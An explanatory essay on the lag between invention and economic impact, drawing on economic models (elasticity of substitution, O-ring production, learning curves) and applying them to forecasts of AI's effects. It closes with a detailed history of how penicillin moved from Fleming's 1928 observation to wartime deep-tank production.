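# Why Inventions Wait for Impact: Production Scale-Up, Complementary Inputs and the Case of AI

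## Invention, production and impact as separate dates

Decades often pass between an invention and its effects on the wider economy. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg dates the start of the electric age to the early 1880s, when dynamos came into use, and notes that American factories showed no significant gain in measured productivity from electric power until the 1920s. Cases like this raise the question of whether a sudden jump in what a technology can do produces a sudden jump in what it changes, and the answer depends on which events one is timing.

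### Five dates

A historian might want to record at least five dates for an invention. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical example, a coating that keeps ice off aircraft wings.

| Date | What happens | The invented coating |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | Someone notices an effect or works out a principle | 1990: a chemist sees ice slide off a new polymer |
| Working demonstration | Someone makes it do the job once, under whatever conditions that takes | 2004: a laboratory keeps one wing section clear in a wind tunnel |
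| First practical product | A customer can use it for a real task at an acceptable price | 2007: a firm sells the coating for small survey drones |
| Mass production | Producers make it in large, steady quantities | 2013: a plant coats airliner wings by the thousand |
| Measurable effect | A figure that matters to people outside the trade changes | 2020: winter delays fall in airline statistics |

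The coating took three years from the wind tunnel to the first sale, and 30 years from the chemist's observation to the airline statistics. Both figures are correct, so someone could use the first to argue that technology moves fast or the second to argue that it moves slowly. A lag should therefore be stated as the time between a named starting event, such as a first working demonstration, and a named level of use or effect. Of the five dates in the table, the last depends most on the analyst's choice of threshold, since a 1 percent fall in delays will appear years before a 20 percent fall.

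The gap between a demonstration and a practical product is easy to overlook because the demonstration is usually the famous event. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa (2022) argues that the first version of a new capability almost always has little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first nonstop flight across it ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Korzekwa attributes this pattern to people racing to a milestone and giving up whatever it does not require. For example, a crew converting a bomber to cross an ocean will sacrifice its ability to carry bombs for more range.

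The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project needed a usable bomb quickly, in secret and with extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many of the practical problems before they tested the basic principle. Korzekwa did not check his patterns statistically, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

### Four causes of delay

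Two terms help describe what fills the time between these dates. *Scale-up* is the work of turning a process that works in a laboratory into one that produces large, steady quantities. A *complementary input* is something else an invention needs before it is useful, such as a material, component, skill or second invention. Rosenberg writes that the impact of invention A will often depend on invention B, "and invention B may not yet exist."

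A *binding constraint* is the input that limits output at a given moment, so that more of anything else adds little. Suppose the coating plant can treat 1,000 wings a month but its supplier delivers only enough primer for 200. Primer is the binding constraint, and a second treatment line would add nothing. If the supplier later delivers enough for 5,000, the treatment line becomes the binding constraint.

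The most obvious cause of delay is that nobody can yet make the product in quantity. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin, for instance, produced too little to save the first patient. The lack of one manufacturing technique can also hold back a group of inventions at once. Jason Crawford gives the example of precision machining in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* Without it, nobody could make the gears, chains and bearings that many machines needed, probably including the bicycle.

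A material or component may also be missing. Crawford's examples are the airplane, which was impossible before the internal combustion engine, and the skyscraper, which required cheap steel girders.

An invention whose parts are all available may still lack the surrounding system it needs. Cheaper generation did little to lower the price customers paid for electricity until engineers also improved long-distance transmission. Rosenberg explains that factories commonly had to redesign their buildings and machine layouts to benefit from electric power, and managers took decades to learn how. Firms with working steam-driven plants had good reason to keep them, and the early adopters were mostly new industries building their first factories. About 25 percent of American factories used electric power in 1910, compared with 75 percent in 1930.

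The remaining cause of delay is that nobody has found the invention's most important use. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio's customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages from one point to another. Broadcasting to the public was the idea of other people, above all David Sarnoff, who later led the Radio Corporation of America. An invention can also wait when its use is obvious but something cheaper already serves it. *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), by Stephen Kline and Rosenberg, gives the example of synthetic rubber. Chemists had largely finished the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap, so the synthetic product had little commercial future until the Second World War cut the natural supply.

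An invention can meet several of these obstacles in turn, and its developers may not foresee the later ones. Kline and Rosenberg compare an engineer who solves one problem and then discovers another to a climber who reaches an apparent summit and finds that it is only a shoulder of the mountain.

A list of causes this broad can explain any delay, because at least one of them will fit. Crawford writes that he cannot immediately think of a gap that his own, similar list fails to explain, and one of his readers fairly objected that such a model is hardly falsifiable. A diagnosis is more convincing when there is evidence of what happened once the missing factor arrived. If output or use then rose quickly, that factor was probably the binding constraint, but if little changed, the diagnosis was wrong or at least incomplete.

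### Why people who forecast AI ask

Forecasters of artificial intelligence care about these distinctions because predicting what AI will be able to do differs from predicting what it will change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, distinguishes technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and attributes part of experts' disagreement to their confusing the three.

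In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median was 2116. Different question framings could shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap between the medians. Both dates are uncertain, though. The first median was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted the previous year, and the second was 48 years earlier. By early 2026, central estimates for artificial general intelligence from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s.

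Informed people disagree about how much the gap between AI's capabilities and its effects will matter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describe a "long causal chain" from gains in capability to effects on society, and expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They contrast their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Alexander thinks much depends on whether AI systems will come to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them.

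### The search for sudden jumps

Kokotajlo had earlier worked on the most systematic attempt to apply the history of technology to this dispute, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The research group wanted to know whether AI performance was likely to jump suddenly on the way to human level, partly because a jump would make large shifts of power more likely and leave less time for warning. The investigation looks for a baseline in other technologies and covers 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the ratings of chess programs.

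The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "substantial" if it was at least ten years and "large" if it was at least 100. They called it "robust" if, in their judgment, it clearly broke with an established trend, because a surprising point in a noisy or sparse series may mean little.

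They found 88 substantial jumps, which came from 63 events. Ten of those events produced a jump that was both robust and larger than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 (two events)
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
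- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor from 1987

The ten cases are not a representative sample. AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions and acknowledges that it was deliberately looking for discontinuous cases. It treats its count as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar trends.

When judging impact, what the trends measure matters more than how many jumps they contain. The researchers classed 24 of the 38 trends as "features," qualities that are good to have but far from the whole purpose of the activity. Sixteen of these were features of products, such as the size of a ship, and they accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six other trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job. They contained two jumps, neither of which amounted to a century of progress.

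Several of the ten great jumps changed very little at the time. Katja Grace (2020) recounts that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years until its owners sold it for laying cable. The 1858 telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week, but it failed after about a month. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles into the air, but its payload was small and its accuracy poor. Even nuclear weapons, which were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

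The few measures close to impact look smoother. Penicillin caused no abrupt change in American deaths from syphilis, and American cotton production was growing about as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 as after it. The printing press seems to have mainly raised the growth rate of book output, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. These few cases, some with poor data, suggest that sudden impact is uncommon but do not establish it.

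Two of Grace's observations also count against dismissing jumps. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be the first sign of a faster period. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. She also points out that the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, although airplanes had been improving steadily and getting faster since 1903. Their speed affected the record only once their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles of the crossing. Impact could follow the same pattern, with use changing rapidly after years of steady improvement, once a product becomes good enough or cheap enough. A jump in capability can thus have little effect.

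### Redesign between the dates

All of this assumes that an invention has dates, but Kline and Rosenberg call it a "serious mistake" to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy at a precise moment. They criticize what they call the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing, with no feedback to earlier stages. In their account, the central activity is design, and redesign goes on throughout. Test results, production problems and customers' complaints send engineers back to earlier steps. Engineers first use what they and their colleagues already know, and turn to new research only when that knowledge isn't enough, which can happen at any stage.

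Their best quantitative evidence comes from a 1958 study by John Enos of four major new processes in oil refining. Enos found that introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year, while later improvements to them cut costs by an average of 4.5 percent a year. Electric power generation also made large gains through later improvements, though it had no landmark invention that could be dated. A power station burned seven pounds of coal for each kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, because of a long series of better alloys, boilers and turbines that were little known outside the industry.

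The criticism is sound. Much of the lag is spent on redesign, but people often picture it as idle waiting and wrongly credit the original device with the effects of its much-altered descendants. Kline and Rosenberg call the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane "at best a frail and economically worthless novelty."

But each of the five dates can mark when some version of a thing first passed a stated threshold, such as one successful test or one sale, without dividing its development into stages. Engineers can keep changing it before and after each date. Researchers already work this way. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) records the time between the first commercial sale and the takeoff in sales for 30 products in the United States. People had conceived of the personal computer in the 1950s, and it became technically possible in the 1960s. The first commercial models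 appeared in 1974, and sales took off in 1982. Over those eight years, prices fell by an average of 20 percent a year and the number of competing manufacturers kept rising, so buying a personal computer in 1982 was very different from buying one in 1974.

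## How one missing input can hold back a large advance

The hypothetical coating plant described earlier could treat 1,000 wings a month but received only enough primer for 200. Its output follows the simplest rule for combining inputs, which economists call fixed proportions:

output = min(A, B)

Here A is the number of wings the treatment line can handle, B is the number the primer will cover, and "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose engineers make the line a thousand times faster. It can now treat a million wings a month, but the plant still ships 200 because it has primer for only 200. If the supplier later delivers enough primer for 5,000, output rises 25-fold, whereas with the old line it would have risen only fivefold, to 1,000.

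### When inputs can partly replace each other

Most inputs are less rigid than this. A plant that is short of primer might spread it more thinly or pay people to recover the excess. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), a number for how easily one input replaces another. The usual formula is:

output = [a × A^((σ−1)/σ) + b × B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

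The constants a and b are the weights on each input. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the fixed-proportions rule. For any σ below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so its term approaches zero as A grows very large, and B alone limits output.

At σ = 0.5 and with equal weights, the formula reduces to something one can work by hand:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 1,000 raises output to 1.998, and even an unlimited supply of A would only raise it to 2. But if B grows tenfold while A is at 1,000, output rises to almost 20.

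In a competitive market, the formula also gives each input's share of total cost, which equals its term's share of the sum in the brackets. A's share starts at 50 percent, then falls to 9 percent after a tenfold improvement in A and to 0.1 percent after the thousandfold gain. Each further improvement in A is therefore worth less than the one before. The economist William Baumol noticed a similar pattern in whole economies, where industries with fast-growing productivity, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of GDP. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

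Computing may be an example. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which one to invert.

### The value of an unlimited input

How much would output rise if one input became unlimited and nothing else changed? Let s be A's share of cost beforehand. A's term then makes up a fraction s of the sum in the brackets, and B's term makes up the remaining 1 − s. As A grows without limit its term falls to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Applying the outer exponent gives:

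new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive this result and apply it to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With s = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so unlimited software raises output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 percent. Jones told an audience at Stanford in May 2026 that "we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software!" His rule of thumb, that the gain equals the input's share of GDP, works only when the share is small and σ is close to 0.5. At σ = 0.3, unlimited software raises output by 0.9 percent.

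The table gives the factor by which output rises for other values. Jones and Tonetti use one-third as the share of GDP for all the work a person could do remotely at a computer.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Input with 2% of cost | Input with one-third of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

The gain is modest over most of this range for a small input, but for a large input it depends almost entirely on σ. At σ = 1, the gain becomes infinite for both.

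Economists do not know σ precisely. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. They report that surveys of the research on capital and labor typically find a median elasticity of around 0.5. They argue that the elasticity for individual tasks should be no higher, because the measured figure also reflects firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines.

The other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept rising. This supports an elasticity of substitution below 1, but the evidence covers only one input over a few decades, and the rise in the 1990s does not fit.

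### When the formula misleads

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so in the software example, all the people and equipment that used to supply software sit idle. If they moved to equally productive work elsewhere, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4 percent instead of 2 percent.

A more serious problem is that a large change alters what people produce. Jones and Tonetti hold the list of tasks fixed and treat an invention as a better way to do an old task, as when a tractor with satellite guidance replaces an ox and plow. That works well for tilling soil, but it would have undervalued unlimited arithmetic in 1940. An estimate made then would have been small, because it would have started from clerks' wages and the price of desk calculators, which were a small part of the economy. It could not have included video games, because nobody was paying for them yet.

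*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this objection to low estimates of AI's economic effect. It quotes economist Daron Acemoglu's acknowledgment, in the work it criticizes, that gains from new tasks can exceed the savings on existing ones.

The formula also leaves out how inventors respond to scarcity. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that a bottleneck creates intense incentives to improve the task causing it, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. The essay also casts doubt on whether numbers fitted to the last 40 years will hold if AI changes how research works. Both points seem right, though a strong incentive does not guarantee a quick solution. The formula is probably most reliable soon after an input becomes plentiful, before people have found new uses for it or removed the next constraint.

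### Steps that must all succeed

So far the missing input has been a shortage of quantity. Poor quality can have the same effect. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components, broke apart because cold weather had caused rubber seals called O-rings to fail. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this kind of failure. Each step has a reliability q, the share of the product's full value that survives the step on average. A q of 0.95 could mean that a worker ruins one product in 20, or that every product loses 5 percent of its value. Leaving aside the amount of equipment and the scale of production, expected output is proportional to the reliabilities multiplied together:

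output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A device might take 20 steps to make, of which 19 succeed 99 percent of the time and one succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The yield, or share of manufactured devices that work, is the product of these 20 success rates, about 17 percent. Perfecting the 19 good steps would raise the yield to 20 percent, while improving only the bad step to 99 percent would raise it to 82 percent.

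The bad step is a weak link, a necessary step whose poor performance holds down the whole result. Unlike the primer, it dominates because it has the most room to improve. When the reliabilities of the steps are multiplied together, a 10 percent improvement in any step raises output by 10 percent, but a step that already works 99 percent of the time can improve by only about 1 percent.

Improvements also reinforce one another. Fixing the bad step adds 65 percentage points to the yield when the other 19 steps are at 99 percent. If the others were at 80 percent, the same fix would add about one point, and the engineers might reasonably conclude that it wasn't worth the trouble. The last repair in a long series can therefore look like the breakthrough, even though its effect depends on all the earlier ones.

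A component good enough for a simple device may be useless in a complicated one, because each added step is another chance of failure. If every step works 99 percent of the time, a product with 100 steps works 37 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 steps works about once in 23,000 attempts.

The order of steps also matters when workers can spot a defect and stop. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. A mistake in the last step wastes all the earlier work, so the most reliable workers should do the last steps.

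*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) notes that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, published a model with the same structure in 1957 to explain why some researchers are much more productive than others.

Kremer assumes that failures are independent and that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. Engineers can sometimes make up for low quality by adding backup parts. If either of two parts can do a job and each works 90 percent of the time, at least one will work 99 percent of the time if their failures are independent. But backup parts add cost and weight, and they are little help when a step fails because nobody understands it.

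### How the delays add up

These formulas leave out time. Suppose an invention needs a new component, a new material and a trained workforce, which take three, five and eight years to develop. If separate teams start on all of them at once, the invention becomes useful after eight years, the longest of the three. If each team has to wait for the previous one to finish, the wait is 16 years, the sum of the three.

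Whether the teams work in parallel or in sequence determines which improvements are worth paying for. Developing the material in one year instead of five saves four years if they work in sequence, but no time if they work in parallel. Many projects combine the two arrangements. If work on the material cannot begin until the component is ready, but training can go ahead independently, the component and material together take eight years, as does the training, and a year's delay in any of them delays the whole project.

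Work often has to happen in sequence because people discover a problem only after solving the one before it, like Kline and Rosenberg's climber who reaches a false summit. Extra money can shorten such a sequence only to a limited extent, because a team can't be assigned to a problem that nobody has found.

Even when inputs are developed in parallel, uncertainty about how long each will take makes the expected wait for all of them longer than the average for any one. If three inputs are each equally likely, independently, to take four years or eight, each takes six years on average. But all three finish in four years only one time in eight, so the average wait for the complete set is 7.5 years.

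### The time it takes to become cheap

An input can exist and still be too expensive to use. Unit costs often fall as producers gain experience, a pattern that researchers have studied since Theodore Wright described it in airplane manufacturing in 1936. The learning curve is the tendency of unit cost to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles:

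unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−b)

The constant b sets the speed of learning. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 percent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. A 90 percent cut takes n doublings, where 0.8ⁿ = 0.1, so n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.8, or about 10.3. By then, producers have made almost 1,300 times as many units as at the start.

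How long that takes depends on how fast output grows. If cumulative output doubles every year, the 90 percent cut takes a little over ten years. If it doubles every five years (about 15 percent growth a year), the same cut takes almost 52 years. The early doublings are the easiest because they require the fewest additional units. A firm that has made 100 units can double its cumulative output by making 100 more, but ten doublings later it needs to make another 102,400 to double it again.

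This comparison assumes that experience lowers the cost, which is hard to establish. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested learning curves on 51 products and technologies. The curves forecast costs about as well as a simple trend in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. This is because cumulative output usually grows at a fairly steady rate, and when it does, the two methods give the same forecast. Such data cannot show whether costs fell because firms produced more or because research advanced over the same years. Falling costs may also raise output, since lower prices increase sales. Wartime orders provide a better test because they raised output for reasons other than falling costs.

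Even a steep learning curve lowers only the cost of the thing people are learning to make. If a component accounts for 30 percent of a product's cost and becomes 90 percent cheaper, the whole product becomes only 27 percent cheaper, because the other 70 percent of the original cost hasn't changed.

### Why investors wait for one another

Learning curves can keep a product's sales low, because its price falls only after customers have bought a lot of it, and few will buy at the high initial price. The developers of different inputs can face a similar problem. Suppose one firm could develop the wing coating and another the primer, at a cost of $60 million each. If both succeed, each earns $100 million, but either product is worthless without the other. A firm that invests alone therefore loses its $60 million, so the project may never start even though both firms would profit if both invested.

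Each firm will invest only if it thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to deliver. The requirement gets stricter as the number of inputs grows, for the same reason that long chains fail in Kremer's model. If a firm has the same cost and reward but depends on four others, it must think each is at least about 88 percent likely to deliver. Bargaining can also stop a project that everyone expects to work. If the coating firm thinks the primer firm will later demand $150 million of the combined $200 million, it will not spend $60 million to receive the remaining $50 million.

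In *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg conclude that ordinary market dealings may produce "too little, too late" innovation in general-purpose technologies and the products that use them. These technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, are used in many industries, keep improving, and lead their users to make inventions of their own. Better chips make it more profitable to design products around them, and better products increase the demand for better chips. But a chipmaker collects only part of the value its improvements create for users, and a user whose new product encourages improvements in chips isn't paid for the benefit to other users. Each side therefore invests less than would be best for the whole group, and each has trouble predicting what the other will develop.

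In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg model how a new general-purpose technology affects a whole economy. In their model, the technology leads firms to invest in complementary inputs, but growth speeds up only once enough of those inputs exist. Until then, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Weak early productivity figures therefore can't show whether the technology's eventual effect will be large or small.

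The waiting problem disappears if one input is worth developing even without the other. The first airplane builders did not have to persuade anyone to develop the internal combustion engine, because it already had other customers. A single company can also develop both inputs, if it has the money and the skills. Or a large customer can promise to pay each firm $70 million on delivery, whatever the other firm does. Both firms then have a reason to start, and if both succeed, the customer gets a combination worth $200 million for $140 million. But if only one succeeds, the customer has paid $70 million for something it cannot use.

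## Penicillin: from a neglected observation to mass production

In 1943 the United States government became a customer of roughly this kind for penicillin, a substance that a mold produces and that kills many of the bacteria behind infected wounds, pneumonia and syphilis. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, had noticed its effect in a culture dish in 1928. Most of the progress came in two short periods. In 1939 and 1940 a team at Oxford purified penicillin and used it to save infected mice. Between 1943 and 1945 American factories raised output from enough for about 20,000 patients a year to enough for nearly seven million. Hardly anyone was trying to make a drug from the mold before 1939, and the many people who were trying after 1940 could not make enough of it.

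### The neglected decade

On September 3, 1928, Fleming returned from vacation and sorted through dishes of *Staphylococcus*, a bacterium that causes boils and abscesses. Mold had contaminated one dish, and no bacteria were growing around the mold. He grew more of it in broth and found that the liquid killed several dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes diphtheria, though not the one that causes typhoid. He named the liquid penicillin.

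Separating the active substance from the broth required a chemist, and Fleming was not one. Gerberi (2024) notes in *Alexander Fleming* that Fleming also had no chemistry laboratory at hand. He left the chemistry to two assistants, Stuart Craddock and Frederick Ridley. They prepared crude, unstable solutions but could not isolate penicillin, and both soon left for other jobs.

Fleming's 1929 paper made it harder for the next chemist to purify penicillin. A natural way to purify such a substance is to find a solvent that draws it out of the broth and leaves the impurities behind. Craddock and Ridley had shown that penicillin dissolves in ether, the first solvent the Oxford team used ten years later, but Fleming wrote that it does not. Harold Raistrick, a biochemist in London, also tried to purify penicillin and failed. He confirmed in 1932 that it was unstable.

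The paper also gave chemists little reason to persist. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, Fleming mentioned treating patients only in passing and expected penicillin to be useful mainly in the laboratory, for killing some bacteria in a mixed culture so that others could grow alone. Sampat (2015), in *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals*, adds that Fleming and his colleagues tried it on a few patients, with mixed results, but could not make it pure enough for a fair test. Doctors could not show a convincing cure without pure penicillin, so chemists had little reason to purify it.

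Many researchers doubted that any drug could kill bacteria inside the body without harming the patient. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) explains that Salvarsan, an arsenic compound for syphilis, had raised hopes for such drugs in 1910, but for 20 years nobody found one for any other bacterial infection, and interest had faded by the early 1930s. It revived in the second half of the decade, when German and French work on dyes led to the sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for streptococcal infections. Fleming sent the mold to anyone who asked, so it was never scarce in these years.

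### What a small grant paid for

Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper and proposed to his supervisor, Howard Florey, that they study penicillin. Oxford already had a sample of Fleming's mould, which Florey's predecessor had obtained in 1930 for unrelated work and a colleague had kept alive. Chain later recalled that a medical use "did not enter our minds" when they began.

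In 1939 Britain's Medical Research Council gave the project £250 to start and £400 a year for three years. The Rockefeller Foundation in New York added $5,000 a year, or about £1,250, for five years. Together, the two annual grants were worth about £90,000 a year in 2025 money. Florey used the funding to assemble a team whose members worked simultaneously on different parts of the problem, each taking the part that suited their training. This way of working was almost unknown in British science at the time.

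Norman Heatley, another biochemist, devised much of the process:

1. The mold grows for 10 to 20 days on the surface of a shallow layer of nutrient liquid, and penicillin collects in the liquid.
2. A filter of parachute silk removes the mold.
3. Workers chill the liquid to 0°C, add acid and mix in a solvent. Acid makes the penicillin move into the solvent, but it also destroys penicillin, and the cold slows the damage.
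4. They mix the solvent with alkaline water, and the penicillin moves back into the water.
5. They freeze the water and remove it under vacuum, which leaves a brown powder.

Craddock and Ridley had got stuck at the fourth step, recovering the penicillin from the solvent. Heatley solved this problem using only sodium hydroxide, a chemical that any laboratory had in 1929. But freeze drying, the fifth step, was a recent Swedish technique, so a chemist ten years earlier would have struggled to produce a stable powder.

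Heatley also developed a test of penicillin's strength. He put a sample in a small glass cylinder on a plate of bacteria and measured the bacteria-free ring that formed around it. The team defined an "Oxford unit" from the size of the ring, so they could tell whether a change in the process had helped even though they did not yet know what penicillin was. Their first powder contained four or five units per milligram. Pure penicillin was later found to contain about 2,000, so the powder was about 0.2 percent penicillin.

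Penicillin worked in mice. On May 25, 1940, Florey injected eight mice with a deadly dose of streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By 3:30 the next morning, the four untreated mice were dead and the four treated mice were alive, although one of these died two days later. In a larger trial in July, all 25 untreated mice died within 16 hours, while 24 of the 25 treated mice were alive after ten days. The team was lucky not to have used guinea pigs for its safety tests, because penicillin is poisonous to them.

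Technical difficulty may explain part of the 11-year wait. Raistrick's failure shows that the problem could defeat a competent biochemist. Similarly, Gaynes reports that scientists at a yeast company in German-occupied Delft began in 1943 with only Fleming's 1929 paper, and isolated the drug after an adviser secretly passed them a Swiss journal's account of the Allied work. But once the Oxford method was public, others could copy it quickly. Researchers at Columbia University read the Oxford team's article in *The Lancet*, began growing the mold on September 23, 1940, and treated two patients on October 15.

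The chemistry was therefore hard to work out but fairly easy to repeat. A small team with the right mix of skills solved it in about a year, but no one with those skills seems to have thought the problem worth a year of their time in the 1930s. Money was probably a smaller obstacle, since the Oxford team needed so little. Still, a similar funding application might have failed in 1930, before the sulfa drugs made it respectable to look for drugs against bacterial infections.

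### Too little for one patient

Florey reminded his colleagues that a person weighs 3,000 times as much as a mouse. The team had to process up to 500 liters of liquid a week to get enough penicillin for tests on people. They grew the mold in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins before ordering hundreds of stackable ceramic vessels.

On February 12, 1941, the team gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection of the face and eyes. He began to recover within a day. The team extracted penicillin from his urine to use again, but the supply still ran out. He relapsed and died on March 15. Florey then concentrated on children, who needed smaller doses.

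A typical course of penicillin took about a million units. In the fall of 1942, the London firm Kemball, Bishop & Co. delivered 680 liters of crude brew to Florey, at nine units per milliliter. That came to 6.1 million units, enough for six patients if none was lost. But purification could destroy as much as two-thirds of the penicillin, which would leave enough for two.

By these figures, perfect purification would at most have tripled the supply. To treat an army, producers needed far more liquid and a higher yield, which in fermentation means more product in each liter.

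### Better broth and better mold

Two British drug companies had turned Florey down, and the country's chemical industry was busy with other war work. In June 1941 he and Heatley flew to the United States, where officials referred them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Its fermentation division already knew how to grow molds in quantity.

The first large gain in yield came from changing what the mold was fed. Andrew Moyer, a scientist at the laboratory, raised the yield by replacing sucrose with another sugar, lactose. He then added corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch making, and the yield rose tenfold. The laboratory's job included finding uses for this liquid, so its staff tried it in nearly everything they fermented. George Merck, whose company had already done some penicillin research, had been pessimistic about making adequate quantities. After hearing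 about the corn steep liquor at a meeting in December 1941, he said that if his laboratories could confirm the result, industry would produce the kilogram Florey wanted.

Supplies remained tiny for another year. In March 1942 doctors in Connecticut used an emergency shipment of 5.5 grams to save Anne Miller, who was dying of a streptococcal infection. She was the first patient cured by American-made penicillin from the government's program, and the shipment took about half of the country's stock. Heatley collected her urine, and chemists recovered about three grams of the drug from it. By June there had been enough penicillin for ten more patients.

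The next gain came from a better mold. Few molds make penicillin. Charles Thom, the Department of Agriculture's leading expert, had 1,000 *Penicillium* strains in his collection, and only one other than Fleming's produced it. Kenneth Raper, who led the search at Peoria, had the Army's air transport service send samples from around the world. Useful molds came from Chongqing, Bombay and Cape Town, but the best came in 1943 from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. It produced about six times as much penicillin as Fleming's strain.

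Researchers then damaged the cantaloupe mold's genes at random and kept the best mutants. The original mold yielded about 150 milligrams of penicillin per liter. The Carnegie Institution used X-rays to produce a mutant that yielded 300, and the University of Wisconsin used ultraviolet light on that mutant to produce one that yielded up to 550. The Wisconsin mutant mostly made a less useful form of penicillin until chemists found that adding phenylacetic acid to the broth switched it to the potent form, penicillin G.

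Sampat, drawing on the historian Peter Neushul, reports that penicillin yields rose from 4 to 900 units per milliliter between 1941 and 1944. At 900 units, the 680 liters from Kemball, Bishop would have held enough penicillin for about 600 patients before losses, instead of six.

### Growing the mold in tanks

Until May 1943, almost all producers grew the mold as the Oxford team had, on the surface of a shallow liquid. Mold needs air, so output depended on surface area. With liquid two centimeters deep, a producer would need about 1,900 square meters of trays to hold as much as one 10,000-gallon tank. Workers also had to fill, seed and empty each tray or bottle by hand, and one Canadian plant used 200,000 bottles.

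In submerged, or deep-tank, fermentation, the mold grows throughout the liquid in a tank. The mold that Florey had brought produced too little penicillin this way to be useful. Raper's group got only three or four units per milliliter from submerged growth, compared with 20 from surface growth. Tank production therefore required a suitable strain, and engineers could do little to speed up finding one.

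Once producers had the strain, they had to supply it with air. Pumps bubbled air through the liquid while a stirrer spread it around. The air had to be sterile because some airborne bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Corn steep liquor, which had solved the yield problem, foamed severely when air was bubbled through it. The drug company Squibb stopped the foaming with a chemical called glyceryl monoricinoleate. Large tanks also needed new cooling systems and better stirrers.

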